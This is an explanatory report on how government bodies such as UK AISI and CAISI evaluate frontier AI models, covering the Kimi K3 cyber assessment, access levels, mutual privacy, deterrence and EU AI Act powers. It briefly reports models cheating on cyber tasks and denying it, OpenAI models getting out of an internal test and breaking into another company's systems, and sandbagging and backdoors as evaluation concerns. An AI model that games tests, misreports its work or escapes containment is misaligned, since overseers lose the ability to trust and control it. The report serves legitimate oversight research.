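# Government-led evaluation of frontier AI models: state evaluators, legal deterrence and cybersecurity resources

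## What a government evaluation of an AI model involves

In a government evaluation of an AI model, staff of a public body test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Ideally before the model's public release, they check whether it could help somebody do things like carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. Most evaluations cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which private companies build. Those companies test their own models and sometimes invite private evaluators (firms or non-profits outside government) to test them too. State evaluators are newer. Britain set up its institute, AISI, in November 2023, and its staff had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

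Every such test requires the developer and the evaluator to trust each other. The developer has to give the evaluator access to a model that competitors and foreign spies would like to steal. The evaluator has to give the model test questions that the developer could use to make its results look better if it saw them in advance, and some of those questions draw on sensitive knowledge of weapons or hacking.

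### The public bodies

The British institute is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is larger and much better funded than its American counterpart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports government backing of £360 million, compared with about $10 million for the American centre that year.

That centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it much the same job, as FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Press reports from October 2026 call it "CAISSI". NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the new name in full, and Associated Press'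 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirms that it was called CAISI until recently. The change probably resulted from an executive order of late September 2026, in which President Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads what NIST calls "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security. It also coordinates evaluations with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications, helps defend government networks and routinely handles classified material.

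In the European Union, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It is mainly a regulator, while UK AISI and CAISI mainly do testing and research. However, the Commission has taken some part in testing. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists it as a participant in a July 2025 trial of AI agents, alongside Singapore, Japan, Kenya and others.

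### One evaluation, step by step

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their short public report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows most of the steps in a government evaluation. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) is the best guide to the rest.

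Evaluators choose which risks to test before they have any contact with the model. They start from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how one of the software's abilities could lead to harm in the world, and design tests for those steps. If the account begins with an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them. In 2024, AISI gave priority to misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards. For Kimi K3, the institutes chose only cyberattack. AISI staff write and approve their experiments, and a draft of the results report, before they receive a model, because a developer close to launch leaves them little time.

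Evaluators then need access to the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who copies them can run it. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and offer an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send text to the model and receive its answers. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer gives testers API access before releasing the model to the public. The developer usually chooses who gets access. The Star reported that when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing.

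Where a model runs can limit what an evaluator finds out about it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July, before the weights were due, and ran only a selection of their cyber tests, which they attributed to the specifics of the model's hosting.

The tests vary widely in the time and effort they take. Testers can ask a model hundreds of questions and have a second model grade the answers against an expert's marking scheme. They can run it as an agent, often on a "capture the flag" exercise where it must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. They can also have specialists probe it by hand, or compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. AISI arranges these tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, a worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual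 work, and a very worrying one leads to several weeks of work with outside experts or human trials.

UK AISI and CAISI used two agent tests to evaluate Kimi K3. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most cyber-capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step route through it, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the same American models.

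A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, so testers want a reduced-safeguard model, a version without the usual refusals or filters. This can be a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, or the ordinary version with its classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off. In one cyber exercise, AISI ran seven models with the classifiers off and gave them access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it too. The institutes also switched off safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures raw ability, and a criminal with an ordinary account would get less out of the American products than the scores suggest.

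Removing refusals is only one part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Evaluators also rework the prompts, fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) and build scaffolding, software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. AISI conceded in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could. In 2026 it reported that raising the cap on an agent's computation changes the agent's measured capability, and even how fast frontier models appear to be improving. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten with a cap of 100 million tokens (fragments of words), so that result is not a fixed property of the model.

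Evaluation results are hard to interpret. A score means little without a baseline from people or other models. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI limited their claim to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already access.

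Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models AISI examined had cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. An agent that reaches the flag by a shortcut has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one under test. A count of successes doesn't distinguish the two, so evaluators have to read the transcripts. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, similarly told Associated Press that an agent's flight booking can be correct even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way.

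The evaluation ends with a report. AISI tries to give its findings to the developer before launch, while there is still time to fix weaknesses. It also shares them with officials and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns what it learns into advice for businesses. The public may not see any of the findings. Up to December 2025, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, and by November 2026 CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press. A good result does not certify that a model is safe, and in 2024 AISI considered the science too young for that.

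### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator can learn depends heavily on the access the developer gives it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines three access levels, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
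| AL1 ("black-box") | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions, versions from earlier in training, filters that testers can switch off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, the design of its safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind its answers, the filters' responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
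| AL3 ("white-box") | The model's internal states, training with the evaluator's own objective, direct inspection of the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, an evaluator can find the obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate the worst the model could do. The model's written reasoning helps show whether it is refusing to answer or is unable to. But nobody can try every possible input, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The developer reveals little about how it built the model, but this access is dangerous because a helpful-only version would also help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack.

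AL2 makes evaluation more precise. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who samples it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), but one who can read the model's probabilities can calculate directly how likely a given answer is. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. However, the probabilities reveal parts of the model's design. A model computes its scores for all possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and an outsider with enough of those scores can work out how long the list is. Records of successful fine-tuning attacks would also be useful to criminals if they leaked.

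AL3 gives the evaluator access to the model's internals. The evaluator can read the model's activations (the numbers passing through it as it works) for signs that it is underperforming on purpose, and use gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output, to search for behaviour that questioning misses. This level also exposes the most information, since an evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model, conceivably even its weights, and would see how the training data was put together. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having the evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the argument for AL3 rests on research with open models.

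They match their levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own reading of a text they admit is open to interpretation, and it overstates how much time developers give evaluators. AL1, the supposed minimum, calls for 20 business days, but UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The access AISI asked for in 2024 (helpful-only versions, safeguards it could switch off, and fine-tuning) falls between AL1 and AL2.

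### Who tests, where the model runs, and what keeps each side honest

People often use "government testing" to mean different things: that public employees do the testing, that the model runs on the state's computers, or that the law forces the company to cooperate. One of these can be true without the others. For example, UK AISI and CAISI are state evaluators, but they work with American developers by voluntary agreement. A law could also require a company to admit a private auditor.

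It is especially easy to mistake where a test of an agent was run, because the test can involve two sets of machines. One holds the weights and computes the agent's next move. The other, the sandbox, is a sealed-off system where that move takes effect. When AISI reports that it ran its tests in its own research environment, it is describing the sandbox, and the weights may well have stayed with the developers. Government-hosted evaluation in the strict sense means that the model itself runs on computers the state controls. A company could record every test question if the model runs on its own servers, so AISI asks for guarantees against logging. If the state hosts the model, the company has to trust officials not to copy the weights.

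Wherever the model runs, the company promises to supply the real model and not to interfere with the test questions, and the evaluator promises not to leak or misuse what it sees. Legal deterrence is one way to enforce these promises. The law penalizes a breach, and a person or company that weighs the consequences will hold back when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. Deterrence is weak when a breach is hard to detect, so a company that secretly supplied a slightly weaker version of its model might never be punished, however large the penalty.

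The alternative is a technical or contractual guarantee, which aims at what researchers call mutual privacy, meaning that neither side learns the other's secrets. Cryptography and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data in use, are meant to make a breach infeasible rather than just deter it, but they cover only the kinds of breach their designers foresaw. An enclave can prove which program it ran, but not whether the company has a more capable version elsewhere. Contracts are less clearly an alternative because courts enforce them too, but the injured party has to sue, usually for money, whereas a state can prosecute.

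A state evaluator can use both. NIST announced that CAISSI, then called CAISI, had signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data without seeing it.

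## Arguments for and against testing by the state

Supporters of state testing think that officials backed by criminal law will protect developers' and evaluators' secrets better than private firms can. Opponents would leave most of the testing to private auditors and have governments supervise them. Both sides want outsiders to do the testing, and neither trusts companies to evaluate their own models.

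### What each side hides and what it needs to know

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use sets to describe the conflict. The model's owner, M, has a set of information, P_M, that it wants to keep from the evaluator, E, and the evaluator has a set, P_E, that it wants to keep from the owner. R_E is the information the evaluator requires from the owner, and R_M is the information the owner requires from the evaluator. "Information" includes access to things such as models and datasets, as well as assurances, for example that the model being tested is the one customers will get.

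A privacy problem exists when one side's private set overlaps with what the other side requires. If P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide. (The paper's verbal explanation swaps the two parties at this point, but the sets are clear.) A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Suppose a public institute wants to test whether a company's AI model could help somebody grow a dangerous virus. The company wants to keep the model's weights private, and the institute wants to keep its 400 biology questions secret. The institute suspects that the model is concealing some of its abilities and wants to inspect its internal activity, which requires access to the weights. The company wants to check that the institute is only testing biology and isn't extracting the model, so it asks for a log of every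 prompt, which would reveal the questions. Neither side can get the access it wants unless the other gives up its secret.

If the institute only reads the model's answers, R_E no longer includes the weights, and the main thing still at risk is the institute's questions. An evaluator who works through a developer's API is in roughly this position. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep what they send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The designers of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions because they didn't want to expose the fully private set to a company's servers.

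The company in the example needs to know that the institute is keeping to the agreed test. A log is the easiest way to find out, but the company does not really need to read the questions. Likewise, the institute needs the results of certain calculations on the weights, not a copy of them. The size of each overlap therefore depends partly on the available methods of checking. Better methods could shrink both overlaps, which is the hope behind pilots with secure enclaves.

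Where an overlap remains, one side will see things that the other would rather hide, and something has to discourage misuse. Bucknall and colleagues raise the option of a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and passes on only what each party needs. They expect this to be politically difficult because companies would have to give up some control. A state could insist on it, but a government whose intelligence agencies might like to use the model themselves isn't obviously neutral. The formalism can't represent that worry because it includes only two actors.

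### Punishment and prevention

Written as an inequality, the basic rule of legal deterrence is that a threat of punishment works when

p × F > G

where p is the probability of punishment, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the offender stands to gain. Real people may respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size, so this is only a first approximation. The figures in the table are invented, and they convert prison and lost careers into money.

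| Invented case | p | F | p × F | G | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator sells test results to a rival developer, and the institute keeps good access logs | 30% | $2 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| The same sale, with poor logs | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| A developer submits a weakened model so that it can launch sooner | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | No |
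| The same substitution, when a digital fingerprint identifies the model | 95% | $1 billion | $950 million | $300 million | Yes |
| A foreign spy copies the weights and goes home | 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | $1 million | No |

In the third case, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion to deter violations, since 10% of $3 billion is $300 million. A law that caps its fines, as the EU's does, can't always raise them enough. When it can't, the regulator has to get better at catching violators.

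The inequality also leaves out the victim's loss. The evaluator who sells test results for $200,000 might cost the developer a thousand times as much. Penalties don't deter some leaks at all. If 500 officials have access to a model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking something because of a grudge, blackmail or political conviction, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. Giving fewer people access will reduce that chance.

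A guarantee that makes a breach impossible doesn't depend on any of these numbers. If the weights physically can't leave the machine, it makes no difference how much the spy would earn or how little he fears an American court. A guarantee that only makes a breach visible deters by raising p. In the fourth case, the fingerprint makes punishment almost certain, so the same $1 billion fine becomes enough. Without the fine, the fingerprint would deter nobody. A private arrangement can supply a penalty through contract damages or a lost reputation, but a state can usually supply a larger one. To this extent, guarantees and state power complement each other.

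Technical guarantees can also fail badly. Suppose there are ten ways to get a model's weights out of a secure machine, and its designers have blocked nine. In this hypothetical case, the machine would stop a thief who picks a method at random 90% of the time, but it would never stop one who has found the tenth method, and he might leave no trace for a prosecutor to follow. A developer worried about foreign intelligence services should therefore put most of its effort into technical and physical barriers, while one worried about an inspector revealing confidential information has more to gain from legal deterrence.

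### The case for public testers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addressed the question of who should employ the testers by comparing who audits whom in nine industries, nearly all in the United States. It rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as uncertainty about the risks, possible harm to outsiders, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the ratings were high. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, and officials were heavily involved in both. Radio devices averaged 1.43, and in that industry private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the state judges only the auditors.

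Based on this pattern, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and expose sensitive information. They would leave routine black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security to a private market under public supervision.

The pattern supports state testing less strongly than it seems to, because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing but did not measure whether the audits work. They assume that auditing goes well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry, which is close to what a sceptic would want them to show. Their rating for advanced AI also runs from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could belong near financial securities (1.5) or above nuclear cybersecurity. Whether readers conclude that the state should test AI will therefore depend on whether they already think it is dangerous.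 However, events since 2024 make the bottom of the range hard to defend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

One argument for testing by the state is that some tests need knowledge that only governments hold. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model could provide detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Such a test may require classified information, and a government's own weapons specialists can contribute to it without that information leaving government. Private staff can obtain security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues think the private sector would find it difficult to develop tests from classified material on a large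 scale, and impossible to do so from the most sensitive material in some areas.

Classified knowledge is a good reason for the state to do some of the biological testing, but not all of it. Thurnherr and colleagues themselves warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. A would-be weapon maker may get the most help from a model that can explain laboratory methods and work out why an experiment failed, and biologists outside government can write questions that test for those abilities. Classified knowledge also has almost no bearing on whether a company keeps proper records.

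One argument for state testing is that developers don't pay a public institute to evaluate their models. A private auditor that competes for a developer's business has an incentive to please the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour private auditing but see a significant risk that auditors paid by the companies they audit will become rubber stamps, citing financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

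Public employment isn't the only way to address this problem. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, who lose money if an audit understates the risk, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers, or an industry-wide levy. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well such schemes work. Public funding also doesn't solve the whole problem. An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one, whoever pays the evaluator's salary. UK AISI and CAISI face this pressure too, since developers give them access voluntarily.

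The state's clearest advantage is bargaining power. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators who rely on voluntary agreements can do little when a developer refuses their terms, because the developer can walk away without penalty. As a result, the company usually protects its secrets and the evaluator gets only minimal access. A state can attach a penalty to refusal, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal requirement could give evaluators so much power that the model itself is no longer secure.

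But the state's bargaining power comes from the law, which can also give some of that power to private auditors. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. An auditor under such a rule has some bargaining power because the developer must have an audit, but it still depends on the developer for work because the developer can choose a different auditor the next year. To make private testers truly independent, a legislature would also have to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

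### The case for private testers under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues accept that public agencies such as the British and American institutes can be useful evaluators, but they object to relying mainly on governments. They envisage private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, who examine a developer's whole organisation, including its models, its computer security, the AI systems it uses internally and how it makes decisions about safety. Governments would set minimum standards, approve auditors and punish negligent ones. They suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts.

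Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would gain from such a market, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Readers should bear this in mind, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. The same applies when a public institute argues for a larger budget.

Brundage and colleagues first argue that frontier models change quickly and that testing them takes rare expertise, which most governments have trouble hiring, partly because they can't match private salaries. They consider this a structural weakness of government. But they also report that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while METR employs about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. In Britain, at least, the government has built a larger testing organisation than either of these two well-known private evaluators. The American centre, which has much less money, is a better example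 for their case. The difference between the two institutes seems to come more from political will than from anything inherent in government.

Political will can disappear, and Thurnherr and colleagues worry that public institutes could lose their funding and become a "single point of failure", leaving a country that had relied on its institute with nobody to evaluate models. They see a varied group of independent evaluators as protection against this. Their point seems to be the most persuasive form of the argument from skill, because it doesn't depend on officials being less able than private experts.

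It's also unclear how many people a state would need. Stein and colleagues took the number of public auditing staff in several industries and scaled it to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. The estimates vary widely, and Stein and colleagues call them preliminary and simplistic. The figures are much lower where the state mainly supervises private auditors, as in accounting, where the comparable number is fewer than 30 public staff.

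The small number is a little misleading, because a supervisor has to know enough to recognise a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from aviation, where overseers without independent expertise risk approving whatever the company has already decided. The state therefore needs less technical skill under private testing, but it still needs some.

Their second argument is that auditors need sustained access. A pre-deployment test covers a system at one point in time, and the developer may change the model, the surrounding software or its internal rules within days. Auditors who return regularly or stay permanently can learn how the company works in practice. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to maintain this kind of relationship, which involves private company data as well as models. Private evaluators have begun with short pilots inside Anthropic and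 OpenAI.

Yet governments already do something similar in banking. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide secure offices in a lockable room and give the inspectors read-only access to the relevant computer systems. Charnock and colleagues use this as a model for protecting a developer's secrets during an embedded assessment. It is also evidence that public officials can work inside a private company and examine sensitive information. However, governments may lack enough inspectors who understand AI, so the dispute returns to whether they can hire them.

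The remaining argument against state testing is that it gives more power to a government that already writes the rules for AI, enforces them and makes national-security policy. Brundage and colleagues would have other organisations do the testing, so that institutions with different incentives and weaknesses share oversight. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of state institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. That would be a lot of authority to base on tests that, as AISI has acknowledged, can't certify a model as safe. A political leader could misuse it to hold back a company he disliked or to approve the models of one he needed.

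Private auditing doesn't necessarily spread power more widely. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of organisations. They blame the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard partly on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position, because they have few possible clients. Adding more auditors would do little to make oversight more independent if they all depended on the same few developers.

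The two proposals disagree less than the labels "public" and "private" suggest. Stein and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both want private firms to audit governance and a public body to supervise those firms. They disagree about who should run deep tests of dangerous abilities. Public testers have the stronger claim when the most sensitive material belongs to the state, as in a test built on classified weapons research. If it belongs to the company, as in a review of its internal monitoring, either kind of tester could do the work, and independence and competence matter more than whether the tester is public or private.

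### Who should write the tests

The organisation that develops a test need not be the one that runs it. Thurnherr and colleagues consider four arrangements for developing tests. A public institute can develop them alone or with contracted experts. Outside organisations can develop them independently, with funding from a public institute, a foundation or an AI company. Finally, AI companies can develop tests themselves, which brings in the most expertise but also the greatest conflict of interest.

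The paper lists eight criteria for choosing among these options, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, how soon evaluators need the test, and whether the test's writers have good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much model access and technical skill it requires, what it costs, and how easily others can verify that the finished test works.

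In applying the criteria, they first identify who could develop the test at all. They then choose among those candidates by asking who would be quickest and who is independent enough, given how bad the harm would be. A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could tell that the test was defective.

For example, they would have public institutes develop in-house the test for detailed instructions on advanced biological weapons, which requires deep access to the model. For help with biological weapons that uses only unclassified information, they would pay several outside groups to design studies comparing people with and without the model's help. They also suggest outside groups for black-box tests of cyberattack, because many people outside government know about hacking and much of the information is unclassified. In the last two cases, they would also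 consider making AI companies develop some tests, provided that others can verify them.

The criteria are sensible, but they come without weights and some of them conflict. Urgency favours whoever can work fastest, which may well be the developer, but independence counts against the developer. Writing a test also can't always be separated from running it, because evaluators often need to know how a test was built to interpret its results. One drawback the criteria don't fully cover is that a company that writes its own test knows every question in advance. In the terms of the earlier formalism, the test is no longer in anyone's private set, which removes both the privacy problem and the element of surprise.

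### Lessons from cars, aircraft and nuclear plants

Volkswagen is the standard example of a company using its knowledge of a test to cheat. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting some cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and made the emission controls work less well the rest of the time. They think it plausible that Volkswagen couldn't have done this if it had known less about the test procedure.

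The case supports keeping test questions secret, but it gives little support to the idea that state authority prevents cheating, since the company cheated on an official test under federal law. The deterrence inequality suggests that even a heavy penalty may not be enough to deter cheating, because software that behaves perfectly in the laboratory keeps the chance of punishment low.

The Volkswagen case differs from AI testing in who controls the product during the test. Volkswagen had to build cars that could detect a test because other people were driving them. An AI developer usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and often runs the model on its own servers, so it could substitute another version without needing software to detect the test. Hosting the model on government servers would remove much of that opportunity. The tests also have different purposes. An emissions test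 defines the standard manufacturers have to meet, and there are good reasons to publish it, but a test for dangerous biological knowledge can work without the developer seeing the questions.

However, keeping evaluators' methods secret from developers can limit what the evaluators find. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could give evaluators more information and deeper access without learning what they plan to ask. Some effort would still be duplicated, but they consider this acceptable for the sake of independence.

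Aviation shows what can happen when a state keeps its legal authority but delegates the work to the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allows some employees of manufacturers to act on its behalf. According to Brundage and colleagues, delegation grew until Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020.

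Both sides can cite this case. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a warning against self-assessment and as evidence that governments can't keep enough technical experts. A supporter of state testing could answer that the FAA should have done more of the work itself. Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved, and put the relevant public staff at about 1,800. The case is awkward for them because it shows that an official body can have legal responsibility and a large staff and still leave crucial judgements to the company.

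The Boeing case is, however, a weak argument against private AI auditors. Boeing's own employees did the certifying, whereas an outside auditor would not be employed by the developer. Aviation is also a mature industry with detailed rules about what makes an aircraft safe. AI evaluators have few comparable standards, so a government has less to delegate. The case is closer to that of a state evaluator that accepts a developer's word about which version of a model it is testing, because that evaluator has in effect delegated a vital check to the developer.

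The strongest example of a public tester comes from nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American power plants, and a federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, requires operators to give them office space and access equivalent to that of regular employees. Charnock and colleagues cite the regulation as a precedent for embedded assessments of AI developers, which would run continuously and give evaluators similar access. A resident inspector doesn't have to wait for a scheduled test or rely on a company's description of its own systems, and can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. These benefits come mostly from being there every day, so a private evaluator could have them too. The Commission's inspectors differ in being publicly paid and working for the agency that regulates the plant.

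The comparison is weakest on secrecy, because someone with enough access to a model's weights could copy the whole product, while a nuclear inspector cannot copy a reactor. An inspector might also overhear research plans valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest controls such as company-managed devices, supervision, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Certain senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor immediately.

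Reactors also change slowly, and inspectors can compare them with established engineering limits. A developer may retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or alter its permissions from one week to the next, and there is no agreed threshold at which an inspector should raise a concern. Finally, a nuclear operator needs a licence, which gives the Commission's inspectors a great deal of leverage. American AI developers don't need a federal licence to train a frontier model, and evaluators have so far worked inside these companies only by invitation.

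## Laws that compel access: the European Union and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a frontier model and to fine a developer that refuses. China requires companies to assess their generative AI services and file the results with regulators before the public can use them. EU law allows officials to examine a model in much more depth than China's filing test involves. By December 2026, however, the Commission's only known use of these powers was to send companies questions.

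### From the first letter to the fine

The EU's powers come from the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. The Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these providers must all keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

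The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Its best-known change delays the rules for high-risk uses of AI. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that this delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none of the marked passages are in Articles 91, 92 or 101.

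According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It had already held such dialogues for a year before August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and anything else they need to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes.

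The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. To check compliance, the AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. To investigate systemic risk, it may evaluate one of the most advanced models without requesting documents first, particularly after the scientific panel has sent a formal warning called a "qualified alert". In an emergency, officials would probably rely on systemic risk because they could skip the document request.

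Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional for the AI Office, so a provider can't delay an evaluation by insisting on more talks.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

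The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on four grounds if the provider acted intentionally or negligently: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and failing to give access for an evaluation. Because refusing access is an offence in itself, a company could pay a fine for keeping officials away from a model that later proved harmless.

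### What officials can ask to see

The AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, gives the details. Officials may ask for internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the list is not exhaustive.

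This goes at least as far as AL3, the deepest of the three access levels described earlier. The Regulation doesn't mention reduced-safeguard models by name, but if a company's own researchers can use a helpful-only version, the clause on employee access should cover it.

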